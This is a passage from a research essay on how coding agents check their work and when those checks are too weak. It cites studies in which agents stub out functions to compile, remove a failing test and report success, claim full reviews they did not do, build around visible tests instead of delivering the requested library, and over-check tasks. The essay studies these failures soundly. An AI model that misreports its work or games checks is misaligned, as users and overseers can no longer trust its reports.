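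The 180 bugs that Naziri and colleagues reported from the agent's tests are better evidence. By the time they wrote, the programs' maintainers had confirmed 109 and rejected three. Only 24 of the 180 were crashes, uncaught exceptions or hangs. The other 156 were wrong results, which a test can detect only if its oracle includes some information about the right result. One of these was in SUBSTITUTE, a function that replaces text in the database ArangoDB. The agent's test compared SUBSTITUTE with Python's replacement function on random strings and found that, for an empty text, it returned null with a warning instead of an empty text. Writing the tests cost about $2.20 per feature in a run over 300 features, so a property test of this quality is affordable for many tasks.

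False alarms were more of a problem. The researchers judged only nine of 30 randomly chosen failures from the agent's tests to be real faults. The 95% confidence interval for the share of real faults runs from about 17% to 48%, so most failures would be false alarms even at the upper end.

Agents can also weaken a test while correcting it. In one session, the agent reported that PyTorch's torch.fft.ifftshift fails when a call doesn't specify which dimensions to rearrange. Its final test no longer generated such calls, so running only that test would have missed the failure. Another test discards every query that the PostgreSQL server rejects. This avoids false alarms from invalid queries, but the test can't detect when the server wrongly rejects a valid one.

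Some properties are hard to test because the program doesn't display the behavior being tested. The manual for cronie, a job scheduler, states which lines of a configuration file are settings and which are jobs, but cronie's output doesn't reveal how it read a given line. The agent worked around this by writing 1,000 settings, the most cronie allows, followed by the line under test. Cronie then reported an error only if it read that line as another setting.

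Results on real programs confirm that the order is partial. Over 12 hours of testing the compilers GCC and Clang, the agent's tests caused four distinct crashes. MetaMut, a tool that generates programs to crash compilers, caused 23, none of which matched the agent's four. MetaMut also ran more of the compilers' code, but it detects only crashes, so it would pass a compiler that quietly produced wrong results.

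### The checks in the Bun port

Bun is a program for running and building JavaScript software. In May 2026 its creator used Claude agents, up to about 64 at once, to translate it from the language Zig into Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes the checks in enough detail to compare what each one found. (Anthropic, which makes Claude, owns Bun, and Sumner works there.)

A large share of Bun's bugs were memory errors, such as using memory after freeing it. They persisted even though the team ran its tests with a memory-error detector on every commit and fuzzed Bun (fed it generated inputs to provoke failures) around the clock. In the safe part of Rust, many of these mistakes are compile errors, and automatic cleanup prevents others. Compiling in Rust can therefore catch memory errors that years of tests and fuzzing missed. Sumner also valued seeing compile errors before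 the code runs, since the fuzzer only found problems after a change had gone into the main version.

The agents translated 1,448 files before any of the code worked. The compiler then reported about 16,000 errors. At one stage, to get everything to compile, the agents replaced failing functions with stubs, placeholders that don't do the real work, and Sumner had to instruct the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds. After the compiler check passed, the program failed to link because its compiled parts didn't fit together. Once it linked, it crashed on startup before it could print its version number.

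Once Bun could start, the agents worked through its main commands and then the test suite, first on one machine and then on shared servers covering six platforms. In two days on the servers, failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the port when every test passed on all six platforms, after confirming by hand that the tests were really running. The suite makes nearly 1.4 million assertions on Linux alone, but fuzzing Bun's parsers after the merge still led to about 15 proposed fixes.

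The port also introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program always evaluates its argument. Rust removes `debug_assert!` and any code inside it from release builds. One `debug_assert!` contained the call that registers a file for hot reloading, which updates a running web page when its code changes. Hot reloading therefore worked in debug builds but broke for some projects in the release builds that users would run.

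Another regression began when an agent set the size of a block of memory to a placeholder value of 64 and left a comment that a later phase should supply the real value, which could be as high as 2,048. The placeholder cut the number of long filenames that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. The code compiled and passed the test suite, but some real projects exceeded the new limit and crashed.

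## When a check is strong enough for the task

The kinds of check can't all be ranked from weakest to strongest, so an agent has to compare the available checks with the task. A check, or set of checks, is fitting if passing it gives enough evidence for the task's requirements and stakes. The requirements determine which faults it must be able to detect, and the stakes (the loss if a fault reaches users) determine how sure the agent needs to be. The evidence isn't enough if another available check would prevent an expected loss greater than the value of the resources needed to run it.

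The same check can therefore be enough for one task and not another. A build is enough after an agent corrects a spelling mistake in a comment above isLeapYear, but not after it changes the rule for century years. If a bank uses the function to calculate interest, even a couple of unit tests may not be enough for that change.

### Matching the check to the change

The V-Model, a scheme from software and systems engineering, pairs each level of design work with a test of the same scope. *VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026) uses four of these pairs to classify the evidence in pull requests (proposed code changes). The table applies those four pairs to the calendar program.

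| What changed | Matching check | Calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| The logic of a module | Unit test | isLeapYear gets a new rule for century years, and a test expects false for 1900 |
| An interface between components | Integration test | The server sends dates to the database in a new format, and a test stores a date and reads it back |
| The behavior of the whole system | End-to-end test | The month view gets a button that jumps to any year, and a script clicks it in a browser |
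| A stated requirement | Acceptance evidence | The owner asked for a month that prints on one page, and looks at a printed page |

This pairing fits the bill splitter. A unit test on 1000 cents would have found the lost cent, but only the integration test caught the mix-up of euros and cents.

Most changes don't involve every level. Dautovi and Wu mark a pair as "not applicable" when the change doesn't affect it, and they don't count a file as changed source code if only its comments were edited. The February 1900 fix changes a module's logic and answers a stated request, so it needs a unit test and some evidence that the calendar now displays 28 days. It doesn't change the database format, so the pairing gives no reason to test the format.

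However, a change can also break code that the agent never edited. Suppose another part of the calendar had compensated for the old bug by subtracting a day from every date after February 1900. Correcting isLeapYear would make those dates wrong. ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), written for a certificate in software testing, distinguishes confirmation testing, which checks that a fix has removed the original defect, from regression testing, which checks that the change hasn't caused harm elsewhere. The syllabus recommends first working out which parts of the software the change could affect.

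*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) proposes the same pairing for agents in general. One verifier would compare each step's result with the purpose of that step, another would compare the assembled results with the plan, and a third would compare the final answer with the request. A rejection would show which level of the work to redo. The pilot covered only question answering and left out the middle verifier, so it provides little evidence about coding. The pairing also specifies only the kind of check, so a unit test of isLeapYear on 2024 alone would satisfy it and still miss the error for 1900.

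### What a pass is worth

The value of a pass depends on three numbers. Let *p* be the probability that the code is correct before the check, *s* the share of correct programs that pass, and *m* the share of faulty programs that pass. By Bayes' rule,

P(correct given pass) = *p*·*s* / (*p*·*s* + (1 − *p*)·*m*)

Suppose 400 of every 1000 programs an agent writes for some kind of task are correct, so *p* = 0.4. A type check passes all the correct programs (*s* = 1) and 90% of the faulty ones (*m* = 0.9). A test suite passes 95% of the correct programs and 30% of the faulty ones. These figures are hypothetical.

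| Check | Correct programs that pass | Faulty programs that pass | P(correct given pass) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type check | 400 | 540 | 400/940 ≈ 0.43 |
| Test suite | 380 | 180 | 380/560 ≈ 0.68 |

Passing the type check raises the probability that a program is correct only from 40% to 43%, although the check never rejects a correct program. The test suite is much better evidence, but about a third of the programs that pass it are still faulty.

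A pass multiplies the odds of correctness by *s*/*m*, which is about 1.1 for this type check and 3.2 for the test suite. A real self-check can be as uninformative as this type check. In the benchmark *FeatureArc* (2026), 52.7% of stages that ended with a passing self-test also passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages, so a passing self-test multiplied the odds by only about 1.1.

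How strong a check an agent needs depends on *p*, the probability that the code was correct before the check. Suppose a test suite passes 95% of correct programs, and the agent wants to be 95% sure that code that passes is correct. If *p* = 0.4, the suite can pass only about 3% of faulty programs. If *p* = 0.9, it can pass 45% of them. A better agent can therefore reach the same confidence with a weaker check, provided its remaining faults aren't harder to detect.

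### Why similar passes don't add up

Suppose the agent runs a second test suite with the same *s* and *m*. If the two suites' errors are independent, only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of faulty programs will pass both, and two passes will raise the probability of correctness to 87%. But if the agent just reruns the first suite on unchanged code, the result will normally be the same, and the probability stays at 68%. Most pairs of checks fall between these cases.

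Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, analyzes the cases in between. In Han's model, each faulty answer has its own probability *α* of passing a given verifier. The share of faulty answers that pass *k* times is the average of *α*ᵏ, which replaces *m* in the formula. After the first pass, the remaining faulty answers are mostly ones the verifier tends to miss, so each further pass is weaker evidence that an answer is correct. The table gives Han's results when half the answers are correct, correct answers always pass, faulty ones pass 30% of the time on average, and two verdicts on the same faulty answer have a correlation of 0.3.

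| Passes | P(correct) if independent | P(correct) if correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

Some faults may pass every check of a certain kind, which limits how much confidence those checks can provide. Suppose *p* = 0.4 and a fifth of faulty programs contain a mistake that no test based on the agent's reading of the task can detect. Even if such tests catch every other faulty program and never reject correct code, passing them can't raise the probability of correctness above 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 77%, no matter how many there are.

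Adding more checks can make things worse if the checks sometimes reject correct programs. Some faulty programs may then survive a long series of checks more reliably than correct ones do. Han shows that the share of correct answers among the survivors can then rise at first and later fall, even when passing a single check is good evidence of correctness.

In practice, a program and the check on it sometimes share a mistake. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined agents that wrote programs for finite element analysis, a method for simulating things like stress in a structure. Of the completed submissions that failed, 71 (28.5%) shared an error or untested assumption with the reference calculations the agent had used to check them.

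Han's remedy is to change the kind of evidence instead of adding similar checks. For isLeapYear, comparing the results with a standard date library would provide more evidence than another five unit tests that the agent wrote from the same understanding of the leap-year rule. *A Model-Conditional Audit of Decision-Valid Quotienting for Repeated LLM Verifiers* (2026) applies this idea to choosing the next verifier by estimating how much information its verdict would add to those already collected and dividing by its cost. The paper warns against assuming that two verifiers are independent just because they use different models or come from different companies.

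### When to run another check

An agent should run another check if the check costs less than the loss it is expected to avert. That expected saving is

(chance that the code is faulty) × (share of those faults the check would catch) × (loss per fault)

In the example above, the chance of a fault after the type check is still about 57%. Suppose the agent can run a 5-minute test that catches 70% of the remaining faults, and each fault it misses will take up 100 minutes of someone's time. The test saves about 0.57 × 0.7 × 100 ≈ 40 minutes on average, so it's well worth running. If the agent has only edited a comment and the chance of a fault is 1%, the same test saves 0.01 × 0.7 × 100 = 0.7 minutes on average, so it isn't worth running.

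A fuller calculation would include false alarms. If 5% of correct programs fail the test and each false alarm takes 20 minutes to investigate, testing after the type check takes about 0.4 minutes longer on average. That doesn't change the decision in this case, but it could for a test that often fails correct programs.

Microsoft researchers applied this kind of rule to human programmers' work in *The Art of Testing Less without Sacrificing Quality* (2015). The paper describes THEO, a system that estimates costs from past test results and skips a test when running it would cost more on average than skipping it. In a simulation covering more than 37 million past test executions from the development of Windows, Office and Dynamics, THEO would have halved the number of executions.

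The expected saving also depends on what the agent does with the result. If the agent will deliver the same code whether the test passes or fails, the test prevents no loss. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) makes this point about agents that act on stored facts. An agent with a sixty-day-old shipping address can reasonably send printed documents there without asking, but it should confirm the address before sending something valuable, because a mistake would cause a greater loss.

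Wang and colleagues tested this by holding the action and the evidence fixed and changing only the loss. Their system checked none of the low-loss cases, 15.8% of the medium-loss cases and 62.8% of the high-loss cases. In ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for agents that use tools, it also spent 33.9% less on checking than a version that didn't adapt its choice of checks as results came in. Neither version approved any harmful actions there.

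Sometimes the stakes are so high that no available check is enough. A program that passed the test suite above still had a 32% chance of containing a fault. If a thorough human review takes 60 minutes, skipping it makes sense only when a fault would take less than 60/0.32, or about 187 minutes, to deal with. For a database change that could take days to undo, the agent should ask for the review even if the suite passes. Running the suite first may still help the agent find bugs to fix.

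### Unstated requirements

One objection to a definition based on requirements is that it seems to need a complete list of them, and people rarely write down everything they want. The owner of the calendar probably expects the fix not to delete any appointments, but won't say so.

Requirements missing from a request are sometimes elsewhere in the project, and an agent that saves effort by not looking for them can do badly. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) gave agents an ambiguous task whose details were in another file. When an instruction encouraged stopping early, agents failed the hidden tests in three of five runs, clearly because they didn't consult the file. Without the instruction, they failed in none of five. Five runs are too few to estimate a failure rate reliably. Weinberger and Hozez recommend that any instruction to save effort still tell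 the agent to inspect the project when the request is ambiguous.

Other requirements are only in the user's head. ISTQB warns that a product can pass thorough tests of every specified requirement and still not meet its users' needs, and recommends that the intended users do the acceptance testing. An agent can make this testing easier. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) suggests, for example, that an agent could summarize how a data pipeline handles missing values but should present a web page visually so that a person can judge the design.

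The objection does limit what a pass can show. If an agent misreads one request in five and bases its tests on the same reading, its passing code will meet the user's real requirements at most 80% of the time. But the pairing and the formula still work for the requirements the agent has identified. The agent has to ask about anything it can't find in the project, or state it as an assumption.

### Rough probabilities

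An agent also doesn't know *p*, *m* or how much harm a fault would do. Asking the model how sure it is doesn't solve the problem. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) found in *Calibrate-Then-Act* that a small model's stated confidence on factual questions differed from its actual accuracy by 62 percentage points on average. After they adjusted the stated confidence using the model's past results, the difference was about 3 points.

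An agent can often decide whether to run a test without precise numbers. If a test takes 5 minutes and catches 70% of faults, and each fault it catches saves 100 minutes, the test is worth running whenever the chance of a fault exceeds 5/70, or about 7%. An agent that puts the chance somewhere between 20% and 80% therefore doesn't need a better estimate.

The same calculation works when the loss is uncertain. After the type check, the test is worth running if the loss from a fault would be more than about 12 minutes. For the comment edit, the threshold is about 12 hours. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) uses this kind of break-even loss to compare harnesses, because the loss from a false pass varies between applications.

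Rough estimates can also improve an agent's choices. Ding and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, tasks in which it had to read a data file whose format it didn't know. It could test its guesses about the format first or just run its code. Without estimates, the model always tested first, even when running the code carried little penalty, and reinforcement learning didn't change this. When the researchers supplied probabilities from a predictor that guessed each feature of the format correctly about 67% of the time, the model began to adapt its choice to the penalties. The practical gain was small. Its average score after training, which counted both correctness and penalties, rose from 0.259 to 0.268.

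A team can also learn the probabilities as it works. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) describes a method that chooses among several cheap verifiers based on their past errors and costs. It consults an expensive, reliable verifier when the chosen one is unsure, and also on a small random share of the answers that the cheap verifier confidently accepts or rejects. Without those random checks, nobody would know how often the cheap verifier passes faulty work. Hajihashemi and Shen tested the method on reasoning and factual questions, not code, but a software team could likewise thoroughly review a random sample of its agent's finished tasks.

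The loss is harder to learn this way, because serious failures are rare and people disagree about how bad they are. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone sometimes has to set the loss by hand. An agent can't tell from a test log how much a wrong invoice would matter to the business, so the owner has to tell it.

### Over-checking

Weak checks let faults through, but demanding the strongest available checks on every task is also a mistake. ISTQB notes that testing everything is impossible for all but trivial programs, and some checks aren't worth the effort. In *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) set three conditions for proportionate behavior: the task succeeds, the agent runs every check the task requires before it submits, and it takes no defensive action the task doesn't require. Stopping at too weak a check breaks the second condition,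 and checking too much breaks the third.

Luo and colleagues ran four leading models on 48 tasks in two versions. When the instructions stated how much checking to do, GPT-6.1-sol checked too much in 2.6% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 5.7%. When they didn't, the rates were 64.0% and 78.5%. Runs with excess checking succeeded about as often as the others, but typically took 1.46 times as long as the same agent's runs with proportionate checking on the same task.

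These rates depend on a strict definition of excess. Luo and colleagues usually counted running the full test suite as excessive if the task called for one named test. In a real project, the change might need that extra run as regression testing. Rerunning a test that just passed, when the code hasn't changed since, is more clearly wasteful.

Weinberger and Hozez found that the runs with the most redundant checking had a median cost 18 times that of runs with none, with no higher success rate. Harder tasks may account for part of that difference. But when the researchers changed only the prompt, agents asked to be especially certain also did more redundant checking and succeeded no more often. In the most extreme case, an agent reran a passing test suite six times.

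*Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) gives agents a rule to run validation once for each state of the code. The rule also implies that the agent needs a new check after each edit. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* found 15 failed submissions in which the agent had changed its program after testing and submitted the new version unchecked.

Checking everything can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. In AppWorld, another simulated environment, Wang and colleagues' agent completed 35.5% of tasks without checks and 11.0% when it checked every stored fact it relied on. Harmful actions fell from 19.5% to 8.5%. Selective checks kept most of the safety benefit, with harmful actions at 10.0%, and the agent completed 28.0% of tasks. In ToolSandbox, however, checking everything didn't reduce the number of completed tasks.

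*SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar advantage for selective effort in coding, although its verifier ranks an agent's possible next actions and doesn't test the code. On SWE-bench Verified, ranking actions at every step raised the share of solved tasks from 75.5% to 76.4%, at 2.26 times the cost of running the agent without ranking. Ranking them only at the 3.4% of steps where the proposed action looked doubtful solved 77.2%, at 1.09 times that baseline cost. The differences in solved tasks are small enough to be partly chance, but the difference in cost is large. In an earlier trial, comparing actions only when the agent was about to finish worked about as well as comparing them at every step.

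## How settling differs from cheating, false reporting and being blocked

An agent that skips an unnecessary check saves time. If the task needed the check, the agent may have settled. Settling has three conditions:

- A fitting check was available and affordable.
- The agent relied on a weaker one.
- The agent treated the task as finished.

A check is available if the agent could run it with the tools and permissions it had, and worth running if it is expected to save more than it takes to run. "Weaker" here means too weak for the task, since many pairs of checks can't be ranked in the stricter sense of the word.

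The table applies the conditions to the calendar program. In every case except the fourth, the owner has asked for a fix to February 1900.

| What the agent does | Settling? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Builds the program and reports the bug fixed, though a unit test for 1900 would take a minute | Yes | All three conditions hold |
| Does the same, and the fix happens to be right | Yes | The agent had no good evidence when it stopped |
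| Tests several century years, looks at the month view, and still misses a fault | No | The checks were fitting, and fitting checks sometimes pass faulty code |
| Corrects the spelling of a comment and only builds | No | The build was fitting |
| Builds, then loses access to the machine that runs the code | No | No fitting check was available |
| Builds, then asks whether the calendar must also handle Julian dates | No | The agent hasn't treated the task as finished |

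The second and third rows show why counting bugs is an unreliable way to count settling. Some agents settle and their code happens to work, while others check properly and still miss a bug.

A harder case is an agent that says, "It type-checks; I did not run it." If it presents the bug as fixed and adds that sentence, it has settled and reported the fact honestly. The owner can now run the test, but the agent has left the checking to them. If the agent instead hands over a draft and asks the owner to test 1900 before using it, the third condition is not met. The owner may still wonder why the agent didn't run a test that takes a minute. If disclosing a skipped check were always enough for an exemption, an agent could avoid ever counting as having settled by adding the same sentence to every report.

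*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) describes an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 that was rebuilding an interactive data table. The agent could install any software, and it considered running an end-to-end test in a browser. It decided against one because "the unit tests cover the logic", and finished. The table later failed 33 of 222 browser tests.

### False reports

Settling concerns the evidence an agent relied on, while false reporting concerns what it then claims, and either can happen without the other. An agent that admits it only type-checked its fix has settled without making a false report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the reverse, in which an agent correctly added four to-do files to an existing six but reported a total of 14 instead of 10.

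Settling and false reporting often occur together, when an agent runs a weak check and describes the result as if the check had been stronger. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent rebuilt a plugin and tested it for 19 milliseconds against a mock client, a stand-in for the program that would load it. The agent assured the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung when the user tried it. Yang and colleagues suggest that an honest report would have included the result with the mock client and a statement that startup in the real program remained to be checked.

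Researchers classified 339 unfaithful claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted or corrected. In 56 of them, the agent had treated a real edit or an intermediate check as proof of some further effect. Of 435 reports in a separate random sample, 37.24% contained at least one unfaithful claim. That figure includes wrong counts and faulty explanations as well as overstated checks, so it doesn't measure how often agents settle.

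An agent's report sometimes contradicts its own notes. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, quotes an agent asked to convert some integration tests. In its reasoning, the agent noted that the code compiled and passed linting, and that it had removed a failing test. In its closing summary, it listed the integration tests as converted. Zhang found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 real sessions. This rate is far below Yang and colleagues' 37.24%, partly because it counts only severe cases. It is also a share of sessions, not of reports.

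OverclaimBench measures false reporting in a controlled setting. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 agents five review tasks: turning a backlog into a planning brief, vetting mathematical proofs, auditing a billing service for security, reviewing an infrastructure configuration, and deciding whether a payments service was ready to ship. Each agent did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. Each task's files fit in every model's context window, so no agent had to skip files for lack of room.

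Smyth and colleagues counted a file as touched if even one line unique to it entered the agent's context. By that lenient standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. The report was misleading in 80.4% of those incomplete runs, claiming a full review in 52.8% and not mentioning the gap in 27.5%. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

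The researchers had also planted defects in the files, such as a fault that an agent could identify only by connecting several of them.

| Coverage and report | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left files untouched and claimed a full review | 409 | 58.2% |
| Left files untouched and didn't mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Left files untouched and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |

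Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. The likely reason is that agents rarely reported a defect unless they had read all the relevant lines. They reported 83.2% of defects when they had read those lines and 1.8% when they hadn't.

The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, probably in part because admissions were more common in the proof review, where defects were harder to find. Even so, an honest report is not a sign of a careful review, though it is useful because the user knows to look further.

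More thorough work didn't make the reports honest either. In another 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues required or prohibited subagents (helper agents that take on part of the job). Requiring them raised the share of runs that touched every file, but among the runs that still left files out, 83% to 100% of reports were misleading, depending on the model.

These rates apply to demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues chose large collections of files because smaller ones didn't reliably produce the behavior, and they developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. The models they tested are also older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

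### Passing a visible test at the expense of the task

An agent cheats on a check if it makes the check pass without meeting the requirement. It might delete the failing test, or add a special case for the one year used in the test. An agent that settles leaves the check alone. In the earlier formula, *m* is the share of faulty programs that pass the check. Settling means accepting a check with a high *m*, whereas cheating raises *m*.

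Ma and colleagues mainly study a case in between, where an agent makes a passing result less informative without tampering with anything. They gave agents a working data table written for React, a framework for web interfaces, and asked for the same behavior in Angular, another framework. The instructions required a library of reusable parts. The behavior of such a library is visible only when an application uses it, so the 222 browser tests ran against a demo page that displayed the table.

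The study had 18 runs of GitHub's Copilot agent, half with Claude Opus 4.7 and half with GPT-5.5. In six runs, the agent had no access to the tests. In another six, it could use them without limit but was told to treat them as "a development aid, not as the goal". In the last six, it had the tests without that instruction. Agents with access could see each test's name and whether it passed, but not its code.

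| Access to the tests | Claude Opus 4.7, tests passed | GPT-5.5, tests passed | Runs where the demo bypassed part of the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 165, 177, 189 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 6 |
| Access, with the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 161, 221, 222 | 2 of 6 |
| Access, without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 221, 221, 222 | 5 of 6 |

Runs with access to the tests scored well, but in seven of the 12, the demo used its own code for at least one table function instead of calling the library. Ma and colleagues found this by tracing the code for four functions: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and keyboard navigation. When the demo used its own code, the library either lacked the function or included a version that nothing used. One GPT-5.5 run passed 221 tests with a single file of 1,758 lines and no library.

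Ma and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the library's resizing method with one that does nothing and rerunning the 29 resizing tests. All 29 still passed in a GPT-5.5 run where the demo had its own copy of the method, but 12 failed in a Claude run where the demo used the library. They repeated the procedure for all twelve functions that had an unused library version, and disabling that version never changed the test results.

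Ma and colleagues argue that this isn't cheating, because the tests were accurate, the agents couldn't read them, and a correct library would have passed all 222. For the same reasons, they distinguish it from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the measure that scores it. The argument is weaker for the run that delivered no library, because the instructions had explicitly ruled out a monolithic demo.

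Those seven runs also meet the three conditions for settling. The browser tests couldn't show whether the library was reusable, but disabling the library to see whether anything broke would have been a quick way to check. When an agent settles for a build, the code is the same as it would have been without the build, but here the tests seem to have changed what the agents made. Agents without the tests delivered real libraries with missing behavior, while most agents with them delivered a nearly perfect demo and a library that was partly unused or absent. Even the Claude runs whose demos used the library included no test files. None of the six Claude runs with access to the browser tests did, while the three without access included 10 or 11 each.

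The run that scored 161 is a plainer case of settling. The agent displayed the test tool's help text but never ran the tests, then reviewed its library and stopped. Eighteen runs on one task show that these things happen but not how often, and Ma and colleagues leave that question open.

### When the agent can't run the check

An agent that can't run a fitting check doesn't meet the first condition, so it can't be settling. It can still misreport by implying that it ran the check.

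In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested agents on ImpasseBench, a set of repair tasks in Python projects with faults added to the working environment. Three of the faults block testing but still let the agent edit code. The agent finishes by calling a tool, where it sets a "verified" field to true or false and can explain why verification is incomplete. Chen and colleagues treat "verified=false" as the right ending for these three faults. The table pools results from eight models.

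| Fault | Runs | Ended with verified=false |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't read the project's tests | 816 | 12.1% |
| The Python environment is damaged | 448 | 37.3% |
| The sandbox stops responding after the agent has edited the code | 816 | 78.8% |

The rate ranged from 11.9% for Kimi K2.5 to 60.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kimi's rate is low partly because 39.6% of its runs hit a limit before it closed the task.

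The other 87.9% of runs with unreadable tests did not necessarily end in a false claim. An agent that can't read the project's tests may still be able to write a script that reproduces the bug, run it, and reasonably report the fix as verified. Some agents also never collected enough evidence to establish that there was a fault. Of 5,674 reports of successful verification across most of the benchmark, Chen and colleagues' audit supported 37, contradicted 17 and left the rest unresolved.

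This may also explain the order of the rows. When the sandbox is gone, nothing runs, so the agent has no substitute check and can hardly overlook the problem. Giving the agent a tool for asking a person for help raised the share of acceptable endings in that condition from 78.8% to 97.9%, but requests for help now counted as acceptable. The tool made little difference in the other two conditions.

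An agent that is blocked from running one check is still responsible for the other checks it can run. If it cannot read the calendar's tests but can run Python, it can still call isLeapYear on 1900, and it has settled if it only checks that the code builds. Saying "I could not run the tests" claims more than "I did not run the tests", so the agent should support it with evidence, such as the command it tried and the error it received.

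### Whether intent matters

The conditions for settling leave out the agent's reasons, and three different reasons can produce the same trajectory. The agent may run a build after every edit out of habit. It may misjudge the task and believe that a build is enough. Or it may be trying to save effort, because shorter runs did just as well in training or because its instructions ask it to.

Some evidence points to misjudgement. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Gupta (2026) tested ten coding agents on chains of 20 requests, each building on the last. The agents declared a request done once their own tests passed, even when those tests had missed a mistake. When asked whether an implementation was correct, they were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. An agent with such poor judgement could settle without hiding anything. But it can still tell whether it ran the code,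 so poor judgement is a better excuse for a weak check than for a false report.

An agent's stated reasons don't establish whether it believed its check was enough. "The unit tests cover the logic" may have been a sincere mistake or a convenient reason to stop. Ma and colleagues found evidence for both in the runs that bypassed the library. Some agents wrote that they were building what the tests would observe, which suggests they knew they were bypassing it. But the same agents' final messages described a complete library, and this suggests they hadn't noticed it was missing.

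Experiments could narrow down the cause. If an agent still only builds the code when a fault would have very serious consequences and a test takes one second, the cause is probably habit. If it writes the right test as soon as someone points out the rule for century years, it had probably misjudged the task. If it starts testing only when tests take less time or effort, it was probably saving effort. Real agents may well have a mix of these causes.

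The owner of the calendar can say that the agent checked its work badly without any of this. An accusation of dishonesty also requires a claim that the record contradicts and some sign that the agent had seen the contradicting fact. Zhang's agent comes close, since it had just noted the test it removed. Even then, Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming by comparing the report with the transcript, so that nobody has to infer intent. People can also share the blame, such as a manager whose instructions reward stopping early, or a user who reads "I did not run it" and ships the code.

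Requiring the missing check is often enough to fix the problem. A rule that the agent must test 1900 before finishing works on this task whether the agent stopped early out of habit, misjudged its work or was saving effort. Other fixes depend on the cause. An agent that misjudges its work needs outside information. Gupta found that telling agents once that a failed request was wrong, and giving them one chance to fix it, raised completion on chains from 51% to 59%. An agent that is saving effort may need different instructions or tests that take less effort to run.

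False reports need a separate fix. Yang and colleagues propose scoring the report separately from the task, by comparing overstated, faithful and overcautious accounts of the same work. They include the overcautious account because a score that only penalizes false claims would reward agents for saying as little as possible.

Intent matters most for predicting how an agent will respond to a fix, such as a good detector of false claims. The detector will probably help an agent that had misjudged its work, but an agent that has learned to look successful may learn to get past it. Yang and colleagues raise this risk about training against an imperfect detector.

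## How often agents rely on checks that are too weak

It is hard to count how often agents settle for a weaker check than the task requires, because an observer has to know which checks the agent could have run as well as which ones it ran. Published studies don't give this rate, but some come close by counting the commands agents run before they finish, and others by comparing the result of an agent's own check with the results of hidden tests.

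### Type-checking without running

*Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (Canedo, 2026) gives the most direct count of how often agents rely on checks that are too weak. Six models each built the same small web service in TypeScript 15 times, from descriptions in five formats. The harness logged every type check and every run of a demo script that used the finished service from end to end.

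| Model | Type checks per trial | Type checks that passed | Trials that ran the demo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1 | 53% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.6 | 61% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 4.1 | 13% | 53% |
| GPT-5-mini | 4.7 | 17% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.7 | 22% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1 | 10% | 0% |

GPT-5 type-checked its code about four times per trial but ran the demo in only eight of 15 trials. Gemini 2.5 Flash never ran the demo, and with three of the five description formats it implemented only a third of the 25 routes, the addresses at which the service answers requests. A type checker would not normally report a missing route, but a demo that used every route would have failed.

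An agent that skipped the demo didn't necessarily settle for a type check, though. Only 10% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's type checks passed, or roughly three passes across 15 trials, so most of its trials probably ended without a successful type check. An agent could also have tried out the service with some other script that the log didn't capture.

The samples are small, so a result of 8 out of 15 trials is compatible with a true rate from about 30% to 75%, and 0 out of 15 with a rate of up to about 20%. The models are also well behind those in use at the end of 2026. Canedo argues that the demo rate falls steadily with capability, but Haiku 4.5 ran the demo more often than GPT-5 and its code had a lower average quality score (6.55 out of 10 against 7.08). The table shows that agents sometimes deliver code they have never run, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often newer agents do.

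### How much newer agents do before they stop

*Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) classified the actions in 143,209 trajectories, including some from more recent models. On 110 Python tasks in the same general-purpose harness, Claude Opus 5 averaged 47.6 actions per attempt and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 12.8.

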